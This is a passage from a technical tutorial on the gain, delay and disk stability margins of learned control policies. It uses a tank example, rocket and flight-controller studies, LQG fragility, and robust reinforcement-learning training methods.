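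The search has to cover decreases in gain as well as increases. Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, recommends testing any controller, learned or not, with the gain doubled and with it halved. Sarhadi also suggests a minimum delay margin of about 10% of the loop's rise time, because the older textbook minimum of one sampling interval is too short on modern computers.

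### A gain factor can move the operating point

A constant signal passes through a delay unchanged, so adding delay leaves the operating point where it was. Adding gain may not. If the simulation multiplies the tank's whole command by k, the policy's integral action brings the level back to 1.6, but now with a command of 0.8/k. The neuron is steeper there. The loop transfer function becomes

L(s) = 2k(1 − 0.64/k²)e^(−s)/s

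and the loop reaches the edge of instability at k = 1.28, far below the computed gain margin of 2.18.

The test reproduces the computed margin only if the factor k multiplies just the deviation from the steady command ū, so that the valve receives ū + k(u − ū). The operating point then does not change, and the limit on k is 2.18.

Both versions correspond to real faults. Multiplying the deviation represents a valve that passes the right flow at the operating point but responds too steeply around it. Multiplying the whole command represents a valve that is too large throughout its range, and the tank then tolerates an error of only 28% if the operators keep the set point at 1.6. The whole-command version also has a lower limit, at k = 0.8, that the linear calculation lacks. Below this limit, even a fully open valve cannot hold the level at 1.6, so the level settles too low and the integral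 keeps growing. Both versions are worth running, and each number should be reported with the version it comes from.

### Choices to make before the first run

The result depends on several settings. Engineers should fix them in advance, so that nobody can adjust them later to get a better number.

The disturbance must be small enough that the policy's slope barely changes. In the tank, moving the command by 0.01 changes the neuron's slope by about 4%. With a larger disturbance, the limit can depend on the disturbance's size, as in the example worked through in the section on misleading margins.

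A short pulse added to the valve command is a good disturbance because it contains a wide range of frequencies and leaves the operating point unchanged, whereas a step in the set point moves it. The pulse should not last exactly one period of the oscillation it is meant to start, because its end would then cancel the effect of its beginning. At the gain limit, the tank oscillates with a period of 4 minutes, so a 4-minute pulse would hardly excite it, while a 1-minute pulse works well.

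The run has to be long because the oscillation grows slowly near the limit. If the tank's gain or its total delay is 1% past the limit, the oscillation grows by about 2.9% per cycle, or about a third over ten cycles. Ten cycles take 40 minutes of simulated time in the gain test and 87 minutes in the delay test.

A simple rule is to divide the size of the oscillation in cycles 16 to 20 by its size in cycles 6 to 10. The run is unstable if the ratio is above 1.1 and stable if it is below 0.9. If it is in between, a longer run is needed. For the tank, this rule locates the stability limit to within about a third of a percent. Once the valve saturates, however, an unstable oscillation stops growing and becomes a limit cycle, so the ratio returns to 1. A steady oscillation much larger than the initial response therefore also counts as unstable.

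A simulation usually implements delay with a buffer of past commands, and the tank's valve receives the command issued a fixed number of steps earlier. The buffer should start filled with the steady command. If it starts with zeros, the valve command drops from 0.8 to 0 for the length of the delay, a far larger disturbance than intended.

A buffer can only delay the signal by whole time steps. This is the right model for extra cycles in a control computer, but it is too coarse to measure some margins. One of Tavakkoli and colleagues' trained controllers had a delay margin shorter than one time step, so a whole-step buffer would only show that a one-step delay exceeds the margin. Simulating the plant with a finer time step solves the problem. Interpolating between neighbouring commands is easier, but it weakens fast signals. Interpolating a half-step delay reduces the gain by 29% for an oscillation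 with four steps per period, which can make an unstable loop look stable.

### NASA's launch-vehicle comparison

Clements, in *Time Domain Stability Margin Assessment*, used this method to check the margins of NASA's Space Launch System rocket. One program linearized the rocket's equations at every second of the ascent and computed the margins, for which the minimum was 6 dB and 30°. Another simulated the nonlinear flight, and Clements inserted the gain or delay in its actuator commands, the same place where the linear analysis broke the loop.

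A rocket's margins change during the flight as it burns fuel and gains speed, so Clements made the added gain follow the predicted margin, keeping each run a fixed number of decibels from the predicted limit until the end of the flight. From run to run, Clements varied the gain in steps of 0.2 dB and the delay in steps of 0.02 seconds, which is about 1.4° of phase at the rocket's crossover frequency of roughly 0.2 Hz. Clements judged a run unstable when the plotted rotation rate about the tested axis showed a growing oscillation.

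The rocket's controller includes an adaptive element that can halve or double the loop gain. With this element off, the upper gain limits agreed with the linear predictions to within one 0.2 dB step in all 18 comparisons. The comparisons covered three axes and three points in the flight, with and without the limits on how far and how fast the engines can swivel.

The lower gain limits agreed less well, with differences from −1 to 2 dB. Oscillations at the lower limit were slower than 0.1 Hz on average, so ten cycles took at least 100 seconds of a simulation that lasted about 450 seconds. The delay tests had a similar problem, because an instability took 10 to 20 seconds to become visible and early in the flight the phase margin changed considerably in that time. The two methods matched closely where the phase margin was steady for at least 20 seconds. The mismatches probably come from the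 length of the test rather than an error in the linear model.

The simulation also showed effects that the linear analysis had missed. The rocket's guidance system, which steers it towards orbit, reduced the lower gain margin, so Clements had to freeze the guidance commands to get a fair comparison. In theory, the adaptive element adds 6 dB to the upper gain margin. In the tests it added 3.6 to 6 dB without the engine limits and 3.0 to 4.8 dB with them.

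### Experience with adaptive flight controllers

Adaptive controllers adjust their own gains during flight, which makes them nonlinear, so their designers had to find margins without a transfer function well before neural-network policies became common. Cao and Hovakimyan explain in *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller* that the gain margin carries over to nonlinear loops but the phase margin does not carry over easily, so they use the delay margin instead. At the time, engineers relied mostly on Monte Carlo simulation, meaning many runs with randomly chosen conditions. Engineers had seen that faster adaptation improved tracking but reduced the tolerance to delay.

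In *Bounded Linear Stability Analysis*, Nguyen, Ishihara and colleagues call simulation the most direct way to find a delay margin. They describe an earlier analytical method that replaced the delay with a Padé approximation and then looked for a Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance from equilibrium that must keep falling if the loop is stable. Even for a very simple adaptive loop, its estimate differed from the simulated margin by at least three orders of magnitude. If a loop tolerates a delay of 0.1 seconds, a bound that cautious guarantees at most 0.1 milliseconds. Lyapunov methods can be cautious for linear loops too. In one first-order example in the paper, the exact margin is 0.604 seconds and a Lyapunov method guarantees 0.167 seconds.

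Nguyen's group considers simulation insufficient for getting adaptive controllers accepted. One diverging run proves that a delay is too long, but even if every run settles, an untested starting state might still diverge. The shortest delay found to cause divergence is therefore an upper bound on the delay margin.

In *Time Delay Margin Analysis for an Adaptive Controller*, Dorobantu, Seiler and Balas combined an upper bound from simulation with a guaranteed lower bound. They analyzed an adaptive controller for a model of the X-15 rocket plane, with a required delay margin of 140 milliseconds. With adaptation off, the loop is linear and its exact margin is 151 milliseconds. With very slow adaptation, the simulated upper bound was close to that value, and the guaranteed lower bound, computed by optimization, was 110 milliseconds. For adaptation rates above 0.01, the upper bound fell below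 140 milliseconds, so the controller failed the requirement.

Obtaining the guarantee took about three hours per trial delay on a desktop computer, even for a loop with only four states, so simulation is still the practical choice for larger systems.

### Tests on learned flight controllers

*A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* applied the same test to a learned autopilot, in which the network sets the gains of a conventional control law. The researchers put a gain factor in front of the actuator and raised it until the loop became unstable, then did the same with a delay Δt. They converted the delay limit into a phase margin with the formula

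phase margin = 360° × f × Δt

where f is the frequency of the oscillation at the delay limit. This is the delay-margin formula rearranged, because the oscillation at that limit appears at the crossover frequency. For the tank, a period of 8.73 minutes and a delay of 1.18 minutes give 48.7°, as in the linear calculation. The frequency has to come from the delay test. The gain test's 4-minute period would give 106°.

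The autopilot's gain margin exceeded 6 dB and its phase margin exceeded 45° at altitudes of 6, 8 and 10 km. The researchers searched only for an upper gain limit, so they did not measure how much loss of gain the autopilot tolerates. The aircraft's speed also changed during the runs, which raises the same difficulty as the rocket's ascent.

Jansen's (2024) Delft University of Technology thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, reviews this method but does not use it. Jansen trained policies to control the pitch rate of a simulated Cessna Citation II and linearized them after every training episode. Jansen then combined each linearized policy with a linear aircraft model and fitted a second-order model with a time delay to the resulting high-order linear system. The fitted model provided measures of handling quality, such as damping and how strongly the aircraft first responds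 to the pilot.

Both versions of the policy reached Level 1, the best of three grades in the US military standard, in every flight condition with a successful fit. Level 1 requires, among other things, an equivalent time delay below 0.1 seconds. This delay describes how late the aircraft seems to respond and is not a delay margin. Jansen had the linear models needed to calculate margins but left that calculation to future work.

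The thesis also shows why good handling grades are not enough. With realistic sensor noise, the basic policy's average elevator movement rose from 0.44 to 6.87 degrees per second, which Jansen considered impractical because it would wear out the elevator. For a version trained to act more smoothly, the average rose only from 0.38 to 0.44.

Sarhadi reports margins for a learned policy and several conventional controllers that steer a simulated underwater vehicle, but gives no procedure for calculating them. In an easy test, a proportional-derivative controller had a gain margin of about 70 dB but a delay margin of only 0.22 seconds, less than 10% of its rise time. The learned policy's margins were 31.5 dB and 0.41 seconds. A harder test added rudder limits, extra actuator lag, a disturbance and noise. The proportional-derivative controller became unstable, while the learned policy kept its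 delay margin of 0.41 seconds and its gain margin fell to 18 dB.

The extra lag acts like a delay of about 0.05 seconds for slow signals, well inside the failed controller's margin. The rudder limits are a more likely cause of the failure, especially since the same controller passed after Sarhadi added a correction for them. Neither linear margin accounts for such limits.

### Comparing the test with the linear margins

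For a smooth policy and a small disturbance, the test and the calculation should agree to within the resolution of the search. The period of the oscillation should match as well. For the tank this is 4 minutes at the gain limit and 8.7 minutes at the delay limit. If the results differ, the pattern often points to the cause:

| Result of the test | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Gain limit wrong by some factor, period correct | A scaling factor missing from the linear model |
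| Delay limit too short by about half a sampling interval | The hold between samples missing from the linear model |
| Delay limit too short by a whole sampling interval | A computing cycle missing from the linear model |
| Gain limit correct only when the factor acts on the deviation | A shift in the operating point |
| Limit changes with the size of the disturbance | Signals too large for the linear model, or a kink nearby |
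| Period wrong | A different cut, a sign error or missing dynamics |

A disagreement of the last kind deserves attention even if the limits happen to match, because two errors may have cancelled.

Agreement between the linear and simulated margins shows that the engineer has linearized the policy correctly and cut the loop in the right place. It does not show that the plant model is accurate, because both margins are calculated from the same model. If that model leaves out a sampling-line delay, both margins will be too large by the same amount.

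### Inserting the smallest destabilizing perturbation

The same kind of test can check a disk margin. The previous section derived the smallest perturbation that destabilizes the tank and expressed it as the filter F(s) = (0.524s + 3.86)/(s + 2.02). Because the filter's gain for constant signals is 1.91, it would move the operating point if it acted on the whole command. It should therefore act on the deviation v = u − ū. In a simulation it needs one extra state x, which starts at zero:

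- dx/dt = −2.02x + v
- command to the valve = ū + 0.524v + 2.80x

With this filter in place, a small pulse should start an oscillation that neither grows nor decays, with a period of 5.2 minutes. A simulation can never show this exactly, so it is easier to test one filter slightly smaller than the limit and one slightly larger. For a perturbation of size c, the tank's filter is

F(s) = [(1 − c/2)s + 3.86(1 + c/2)] / [(1 + c/2)s + 3.86(1 − c/2)]

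The limit is c = 0.624. The oscillation should shrink by about a tenth per cycle when c is 5% smaller, and grow by about as much when c is 5% larger. If both runs behave as predicted, the computed disk margin is accurate in this direction. The test tries only one perturbation from the disk, so it cannot confirm the margin in every direction.

For a multi-loop margin, each channel has its own filter, and the engineer has to insert all of them at the same time. For the spinning satellite from the previous section, the filters are constant gains.

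### Measuring L in the closed loop

Engineers can also measure L without a plant model. They leave the loop closed and add a small sine wave d to the command at the loop break. Let u₁ be the deviation on the policy's side of this point and u₂ = u₁ + d the deviation on the valve's side. The wave travels round the loop and returns as u₁ = −Lu₂, so at the injected frequency

L(iω) = −U₁/U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are complex numbers that represent the amplitude and phase of the two signals. To find them, the engineer waits for the initial transient to fade, multiplies each signal by a sine and a cosine at the injected frequency, and averages over a whole number of periods. Feedback keeps the plant at its operating point throughout.

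In the tank, suppose that d has an amplitude of 0.005 and a frequency of 1.57 radians per minute, where the phase of L is −180°. The amplitude is then 0.0092 on the valve's side (u₂) and 0.0042 on the policy's side (u₁), and the two signals are in phase. The ratio of u₁ to u₂ is 0.458, so the gain margin is 1/0.458, or 2.18. An easy mistake is to divide u₁ by d instead of by u₂. This gives the magnitude of T, the complementary sensitivity, and treating it as the magnitude of L would put the gain margin at only 1.18.

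Repeating the measurement at other frequencies gives the curve of L, and the earlier formulas then give the gain, phase, delay and disk margins. The same measurement can also show how close to linear the loop is, because a linear loop returns only the injected frequency. The tank's neuron adds a component at twice the injected frequency, which is about 1% of the main component when the command swings by ±0.01 and 11% when it swings by ±0.1.

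### Limits on a running plant

On a real plant, noise and disturbances also travel round the loop and bias the measurement. With no injected signal, u₁ and u₂ are identical and the formula returns L = −1, the critical point, so an injected wave that is too weak makes a loop with ample margins look close to instability. Correlating both u₁ and u₂ with the injected wave d before taking their ratio corrects this, because disturbances unrelated to d average out if the measurement lasts long enough.

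Slow processes take a long time to test. At 0.3 radians per minute, one period lasts 21 minutes and ten last three and a half hours, during which a change in load or set point may move the operating point. Injecting several frequencies at once saves time, but each wave must be smaller to keep the total signal within the linear range.

The wave's amplitude is also a compromise. A valve with friction may not move in response to a small command, but a large wave disturbs production and moves the policy away from its operating point. The loop also amplifies the wave at frequencies where |S| is above 1. In the tank, the signal that reaches the valve can be about twice as large as the injected one.

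Finding the limit by adding gain or delay is rarely acceptable on a running plant, because the last step of the search makes the plant unstable. Measuring L instead gives the margins while the loop remains stable. Sarhadi notes that experienced engineers run gain tests of 6 dB or more on hardware-in-the-loop simulators, in which real control hardware operates a simulated plant. Such a simulator includes the real computing delays and can go unstable without damage, but the plant is still a model.

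## How training shapes the margins a policy ends up with

Training sets a policy's margins, usually without anyone specifying them. They depend in large part on the reward, the measurements available to the policy and the structure of the network.

### What a performance reward leaves out

The reward measures a policy's behaviour on one simulator, with one process gain and one delay. Two policies can therefore earn the same return (the total reward over a run) even if a 1% change in gain would destabilize one of them.

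The tank shows when this matters. Near u = 0.8, its loop transfer function is ke^(−θs)/s, with k = 0.72 and a delay θ of one minute. Suppose that training can change only k, and that it minimizes the integral of the squared error after a small step in the set point. Per unit of step size squared, this integral is

J = (1 + sin kθ) / (2k cos kθ)

and it is smallest when kθ = 0.739. With the correct delay, training would therefore choose k = 0.739, which gives a gain margin of 2.13 and a delay margin of 1.13 minutes. These margins are respectable because the simulator's own delay makes an aggressive policy oscillate and lose reward.

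If the simulator's delay is only 0.4 minutes, the best k is 1.85. In the simulator, this setting gives a J 34% lower than k = 0.72 does, but the real tank is unstable for any k above 1.57. If the simulator has no delay, J is 1/(2k), so raising the gain always lowers J.

High gain near the set point reduces the cost even more when the policy has no integral action. Such a policy with slope K leaves a steady error of 2d/(1 + 2K) in the tank after a constant disturbance d at the valve, and in a long episode this error dominates the cost. Raising K from 3.6 to 7 reduces the squared error by 70%, but it also reduces the gain margin from 2.27 to 1.17 and the delay margin from 1.4 minutes to 11 seconds.

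Exploration during training can also make a policy overreact to small changes in its inputs. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) explain in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* that the random noise added to actions creates rapid signals, some of which happen to earn high rewards, and that the algorithm then fits the policy to those signals.

*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) points out that the return is also a poor test of stability itself. An oscillation of amplitude 0.01 around the set point adds only 0.00005 to the mean squared error, so a policy that never settles can score almost as well as one that does. Imitating an optimal controller more closely does not ensure a larger margin either. In the quadcopter study, adding a second hidden layer reduced the imitation error but also reduced the critical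 delay.

### Optimal control with and without the full state

For a linear plant and a quadratic cost, engineers can calculate the optimal policy exactly, and from it the margins that perfect training would produce. The cost is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R set the penalties on the state x and the command u. If the policy measures the whole state, the optimum is a fixed gain, u = −Kx, called the linear quadratic regulator (LQR).

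Like the aircraft controller in the section on disk margins, this regulator is guaranteed to tolerate any gain factor above ½ and at least 60° of phase change at the actuator command. Bernhardsson and Åström add in *Control System Design* that the guarantee requires a cost with no term mixing states and commands. Postlethwaite (2000) noted in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* that a sampled controller only approaches these margins as its sampling rate rises.

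A guaranteed phase margin of 60° does not fix the delay margin, which also depends on the crossover frequency. At a crossover of 10 radians per second, 60° of phase corresponds to 0.105 seconds of delay. A cost function that penalizes slow responses more heavily raises the crossover, so the same phase margin tolerates less delay.

In most plants, sensors measure only part of the state. With noisy, partial measurements, the optimal policy is linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, which combines the LQR gain with a Kalman filter that estimates the state from past measurements and a plant model. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that LQG control has no guaranteed margins.

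The proof is a counterexample with two states, one command and one measurement:

- dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
- dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
- y = x₁ + v

Here w is process noise of intensity σ and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal regulator gain is f(1, 1), with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gain is d(1, 1), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the real plant multiplies the command by m while the filter assumes a factor of 1, the constant term of the closed-loop polynomial is 1 + (1 − m)fd. The loop is therefore unstable for any m above

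1 + 1/(fd)

For q = σ = 1 this limit is 1.056, and for q = σ = 1000 it is 1.0009. Past the limit, the polynomial has a positive real root, so the state diverges without oscillating. The margin vanishes as the control penalty becomes relatively small or the process noise becomes large. Designers of the time often made these changes to improve a controller's sensitivity. Doyle adds that stable plants can have equally fragile optimal controllers.

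The notes *doyle counterexample* compare several controllers for this plant with q = 1:

| Controller | Gain limits | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, full state | 0.47 to ∞ | 61.8° | 0.270 |
| LQG, σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9.0° | 0.132 |
| LQG with other noise weights, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 | 61.4° | 0.270 |
| PID, tuned by a simple rule | 0.33 to ∞ | 46.1° | 0.077 |

The last two controllers both use only y, yet the PID controller has a much larger gain margin than the LQG controller, though a shorter delay margin. Partial measurement therefore does not force the margins to be small. The LQG controller in the second row is fragile because it is optimal for one particular model of the plant and its noise.

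### Random search on a fragile plant

Reinforcement learning with partial observations includes LQG control as a special case. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Venkataraman and Seiler used this connection to test whether a learning algorithm with no access to the plant model would produce a fragile controller, as LQG design can.

The researchers sampled Doyle's plant every 0.1 seconds and set q and σ to 1000. The policy was a linear controller with two internal states and four adjustable parameters, not a neural network. The algorithm drew 100,000 random parameter sets from a box and kept the one with the lowest cost. To save time, the researchers computed each cost exactly from the closed-loop equations. A real learning algorithm would have to estimate it from many noisy simulations.

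| | Optimal LQG | Best policy found |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 137,300 | 148,900 |
| Gain limits | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9626 to 1.0059 |
| Phase margin | 0.070° | 0.396° |
| Disk margin α | 0.0007 | 0.0058 |

(The paper reports the disk margin as the largest gain factor in the disk. The table converts it to α.)

The learned policy's LQG cost was 8% above the optimum, and a gain increase of 0.6% would destabilize the closed loop. Its margins are slightly larger than the optimal LQG controller's only because the search stopped before reaching the optimum. With more samples, the policy would converge to that controller, so better training on this plant reduces the margins. A recurrent neural network would have the same problem, because the linear LQG controller is optimal among all policies that use past measurements, including nonlinear ones.

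Training with stronger process noise made the margins smaller on this plant, although one might expect it to help. Process noise enters the loop regardless of what the policy does, while a gain error multiplies the policy's own commands.

Venkataraman and Seiler therefore included the error in training by multiplying the command by 1 + δ. They drew δ at random between −b and b for each trial and averaged the cost over these draws. If some gain in that range destabilizes the loop, the cost over a long run grows without limit, so the search tends to reject the policy. They tried six values of b from 0 to 0.5 and repeated the search 100 times for each.

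The disk margin rose with b, and so did the cost on the unperturbed plant. The plot of the costs extends to 3.5 million, about 25 times the optimum, and the plot of the disk margins extends to α = 0.46. Greater robustness raises the cost this much because the plant is unstable and the policy observes only one of the plant's two states.

Robustness required a smaller increase in cost in their other example, a simplified flexible aircraft with a slow rigid motion and a lightly damped vibration ten times faster. The optimal LQG controller has a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of α = 0.009. In 100 searches without perturbation, the best policies had costs between 0.0076 and 0.0087, but their disk margins ranged from 0.012 to 0.33. Policies with nearly the same reward could therefore have almost no margin or a moderate one. With perturbation, the margins rose again, and the plotted costs extend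 only to 0.013, or 1.8 times the optimum.

On the tank, the same treatment would change little. Averaging J over gain errors of up to 50% lowers the best k from 0.74 to 0.70 and raises the gain margin from 2.13 to 2.25. The original optimum already tolerates every gain in the range, so the perturbations rarely worsen its performance much. Training with perturbations mostly protects against the errors it includes, and varying the gain does not test for extra delay.

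### Fragile loops need more data

Plants with fragile optimal controllers are also hard to learn to control. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, proved a lower bound on the excess cost, meaning the amount by which a learned controller's cost exceeds the optimum. For one unknown plant parameter and N recorded experiments, the bound is

excess cost ≥ H / (4 · F · N)

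where H measures how sharply the cost rises when the controller assumes a wrong parameter value, and F is the Fisher information, which measures how much one experiment reveals about the parameter. The bound applies to any algorithm that turns recorded data into a stabilizing linear controller, once N is large enough. It describes the worst case among plants close to the given one. Feeding the policy a stack of past measurements, a common remedy for partial observation, cannot avoid it.

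They apply the bound to a sampled variant of Doyle's plant, in which a single parameter s sets both the control penalty and the measurement noise. As s shrinks, H grows like 2048/s^(3/2), while F approaches a constant if a fixed stabilizing controller collects the data. Making s a hundred times smaller therefore takes a thousand times as much data to reach the same excess cost.

Policy-gradient methods estimate which change in the weights would improve the reward, then adjust the weights in that direction. *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (2022) shows that these estimates become noisy for loops close to instability. Moving or adding a sensor may improve both the margin and the training speed.

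### Networks with a built-in local gain

If the full state is available, the designer can fix the policy's slope at the target and let training shape the rest. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues did this in their 2022 aircraft paper. With the target at x = 0 and commands taken as deviations from equilibrium, one of their architectures is

u = s( clip(−Kx) + N(x) − N(0) − N′(0)x )

where N is an ordinary network, N′(0) its Jacobian at the target, K the LQR gain, and s the smooth output limit with a slope of 1 at the equilibrium. Subtracting N(0) makes the target an equilibrium. Subtracting N′(0)x removes the network's contribution to the slope there, so the policy's Jacobian at the target is exactly −K, however badly the training went.

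Their 2021 networks lacked the last term, so the slope was −K + N′(0), and local stability depended on training to keep N′(0) from destabilizing the system. The extra term slows training because the Jacobian has to be evaluated at every step, but the finished policy can store the Jacobian. Another design avoids the Jacobian by having the network output a matrix that multiplies x and vanishes at the target.

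The paper proves local asymptotic stability, meaning that small deviations decay to zero, but does not state a margin for the network. Since the linearized loop is the LQR loop, however, it has the LQR gain range from ½ upwards and the 60° phase margin, in continuous time and with exact state measurements. If K comes from an inaccurate plant model, these margins hold for the model, and the mismatch with the real plant uses up part of them. If a filter estimates the state, the margins are no longer guaranteed, by Doyle's result.

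The fixed slope can hold in only a very small neighbourhood. For example, suppose there is a single state and N(x) = tanh(10x). At x = 0, the slope of the command before the output limit is −K for any weights. At x = 0.2, if the clip is inactive, the slope is −K − 9.3, because the neuron has levelled off but the subtracted linear term keeps its full slope.

Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, wanted a similar local gain without knowing the plant. They were trying to stop a common fault of trained policies, which bring the system close to the target and then oscillate around it indefinitely. Their algorithm works alongside ordinary reinforcement learning:

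1. Near the target, apply no action and record how the state moves, then fit the plant's matrix A by least squares.
2. Record further steps with non-zero actions and fit the input matrix B.
3. Compute the LQR gain from A and B.
4. Add a penalty to the training loss for the difference between the policy's Jacobian and this gain, and another for a non-zero action at the target.
5. After training, subtract whatever action remains at the target.

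The penalty is necessary because a nearly optimal network is only certain to keep the state close to the target, as the 2021 theorem on small command errors shows. Convergence to the target also requires the slope to be right.

In simulations of a pendulum, a cart-pole and two quadrotor models, the best standard algorithm reached a small region around the target, but only the new method settled completely. The convergence proof assumes that the estimated gain approaches the true one and that the learning algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimal policy. A penalty only pulls the slope towards the LQR gain, whereas the 2022 architecture sets it exactly. The paper does not calculate gain or delay margins, so an engineer would still have to linearize the finished policy and compute them.

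### Stability during training of a ReLU policy

*Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe, 2026) uses "stability margin" to mean speed of decay, not tolerance to gain or delay errors. For the plant x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), it defines the stability margin of a gain K as 1 − |a + bK|, the fraction by which the state shrinks at each step.

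One theorem covers gradient descent on the weights of a one-layer ReLU network without biases, added to a stabilizing linear controller. The network's only kink is at zero, so the combined policy consists of two gains, one for positive states and one for negative ones. If the network is wide enough, the initial weights are suitably scaled and the steps are small, then with high probability every policy during training is stabilizing and both gains converge to the optimum. The proof uses the fact that the gradient always moves each gain towards a value at least as stable as the optimal one.

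In their numerical example, a = 1.1 and b = 0.1, and the linear controller has a gain of −1.05. The classical margins follow directly from these values:

| Gain K | Their stability margin | Gain limits | One extra sample of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.05 (baseline controller) | 0.005 | 0.95 to 20 | stable |
| −8.18 (optimum) | 0.72 | 0.12 to 2.57 | stable |
| −11 (fastest decay) | 1 | 0.09 to 1.91 | unstable |

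As the policy moves from the baseline to the optimum, the paper's margin grows from 0.005 to 0.72. The lower gain limit improves greatly, but the upper one falls from 20 to 2.57. The gain with the largest margin by the paper's definition cannot tolerate a delay of one sample. The theorem shows that ordinary training need not pass through unstable policies, but it covers only the case of one fully measured state, an exact gradient and no noise.

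### Smoothness penalties

Much recent work on trained policies aims to make their actions smooth. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) divides these methods into architectures that limit how sharply the network's output can change with its input and penalties added to the training loss. Both are meant to reduce the policy's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it.

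Xie and colleagues penalize the policy's slope directly by adding to the loss ten times the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. They trained a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded motions and measured the share of the action signal's energy above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human control. The penalty reduced this share from 27.1% to 5.6% for a table-tennis footwork drill and from 8.8% to 2.1% for walking. The more common remedy, a reward term that penalizes changes in action from one step to the next, needed separate tuning for each motion. A weight that worked well for walking made the backflip impossible to learn.

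With a standard network, the Jacobian penalty made each training step about 1.5 times slower and nearly doubled the number of steps. The researchers therefore also trained a network that outputs a feedback matrix depending only on the reference motion. Its Jacobian is that matrix, so the penalty adds almost no computation. With this network, the high-frequency share for the footwork drill fell to 1.3%.

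A smaller slope usually means a lower loop gain, which helps a stable plant like the tank tolerate extra gain and delay but can be dangerous for an unstable plant. In the table of gains above, a 5% loss of actuator gain destabilizes the smoothest policy (K = −1.05), so a smoothness score can't replace a margin calculation. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) adds that smoothing a policy over the whole state space limits what it can express, which is why some methods smooth only between neighbouring states.

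### Rewarding the margin itself

A more direct approach is to measure the margin during training and reward it. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* did this with a policy of four linear gains for a Furuta pendulum, an upright pendulum on a rotating arm. For each candidate policy, the algorithm ran one set of trials for performance and another for robustness. The robustness trials used bisection to run the gain and delay tests from the previous section.

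The algorithm searched for the best trade-offs between return and margin, and the researchers picked a policy near the bend of the resulting curve. They trained five policies per method in simulation and tested each policy five times on the real pendulum. A test failed if the pendulum tilted by more than 20°.

| Training objective | Unchanged | Motor noise | Sensor noise | 2 g added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
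| Return only | 80% failed | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Return and delay margin | 32% | 20% | 20% | 84% |
| Return and lower gain margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers suggest that the gain margin did better because it was less noisy to estimate. Another possible explanation is that an upright pendulum falls when the feedback is too weak, and extra mass makes the same motor voltage less effective. The most useful margin to reward is probably the one that matches the errors expected on the real equipment.

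The method has no formal guarantee. Some policies that looked stable in five-second trials failed in longer simulations. Two hundred rounds of search were enough for four parameters, but a network with thousands of weights would need a different optimizer. Junnarkar and colleagues instead constrain a neural network's training so that every update keeps a guaranteed disk margin (discussed with the other guarantees for nonlinear policies).

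## Where margins at one operating point mislead

A local margin guarantees only that small disturbances still die out after any change in gain or delay within the margin, as long as the change leaves the operating point in place. The reason, which *Conditions for asymptotic stability of first order scalar differential-difference equation* (2022) states for loops with delay, is that small enough deviations in a nonlinear loop decay exponentially if every solution of the linearized loop decays.

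The principle does not quantify "small enough". A local margin gives no information about the size of the region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its operating point.

For the tank, the region can be worked out. The level y obeys 10 dy/dt + y = 2u(t − 1), and the neuron's input is z = 10e + I. Differentiating z and substituting the first equation gives

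dz/dt = r − 2 tanh(z(t − 1))

where r is the set point. Kennedy and Stumpf (2015), in *Multiple slowly oscillating periodic solutions for x'(t) = f(x(t-1)) with negative feedback*, review what mathematicians know about equations of this form. They cite a theorem by Liz and Röst for smooth, strictly decreasing curves f with a negative Schwarzian derivative, a combination of the first three derivatives that equals −2 everywhere for tanh. If the slope at the rest point is no steeper than −3/2, the loop returns from every starting state.

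At a set point of 1.6 the slope is −0.72, so the tank's region of attraction is the whole state space. This remains true for gain factors up to 2.08 (applied to the deviation from the steady command) and for extra delays up to 1.08 minutes. The local limits are 2.18 and 1.18 minutes, so the local margins only slightly overstate the gain and delay at which the tank still converges from every state. Small changes to the example can make the local margins much less accurate.

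### Another operating point

The tank's loop gain near a steady command u is k = 2(1 − u²), and the loop is stable only if k is below π/2, or 1.57. Moving the set point changes u and therefore every margin:

| Set point | Steady command | Loop gain k | Gain margin | Phase margin | Delay margin (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | unstable | – | – |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 4.1° | 0.05 |
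| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 16.7° | 0.23 |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.02 | 1.54 | 31.6° | 0.54 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 2.18 | 48.7° | 1.18 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 4.13 | 68.2° | 3.13 |

For positive set points, the policy meets the conventional margins of 6 dB and 45° only from 1.56 to the valve's limit at 2. The loop is unstable between −0.93 and 0.93. An engineer who linearized only at 1.6 would approve a policy that oscillates over nearly half of its range.

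The oscillation at a set point of 0 can be calculated exactly. Kennedy and Stumpf explain the method, which Kaplan and Yorke introduced in 1974 for odd curves, those with f(−x) = −f(x). If an oscillation has a period of exactly four delays and its second half is the negative of its first, then the present value p and the value q one delay earlier obey two differential equations without delay, dp/dt = f(q) and dq/dt = −f(p). These equations have a periodic solution at every amplitude, and a solution whose period is exactly four delays is also an oscillation of the delayed loop.

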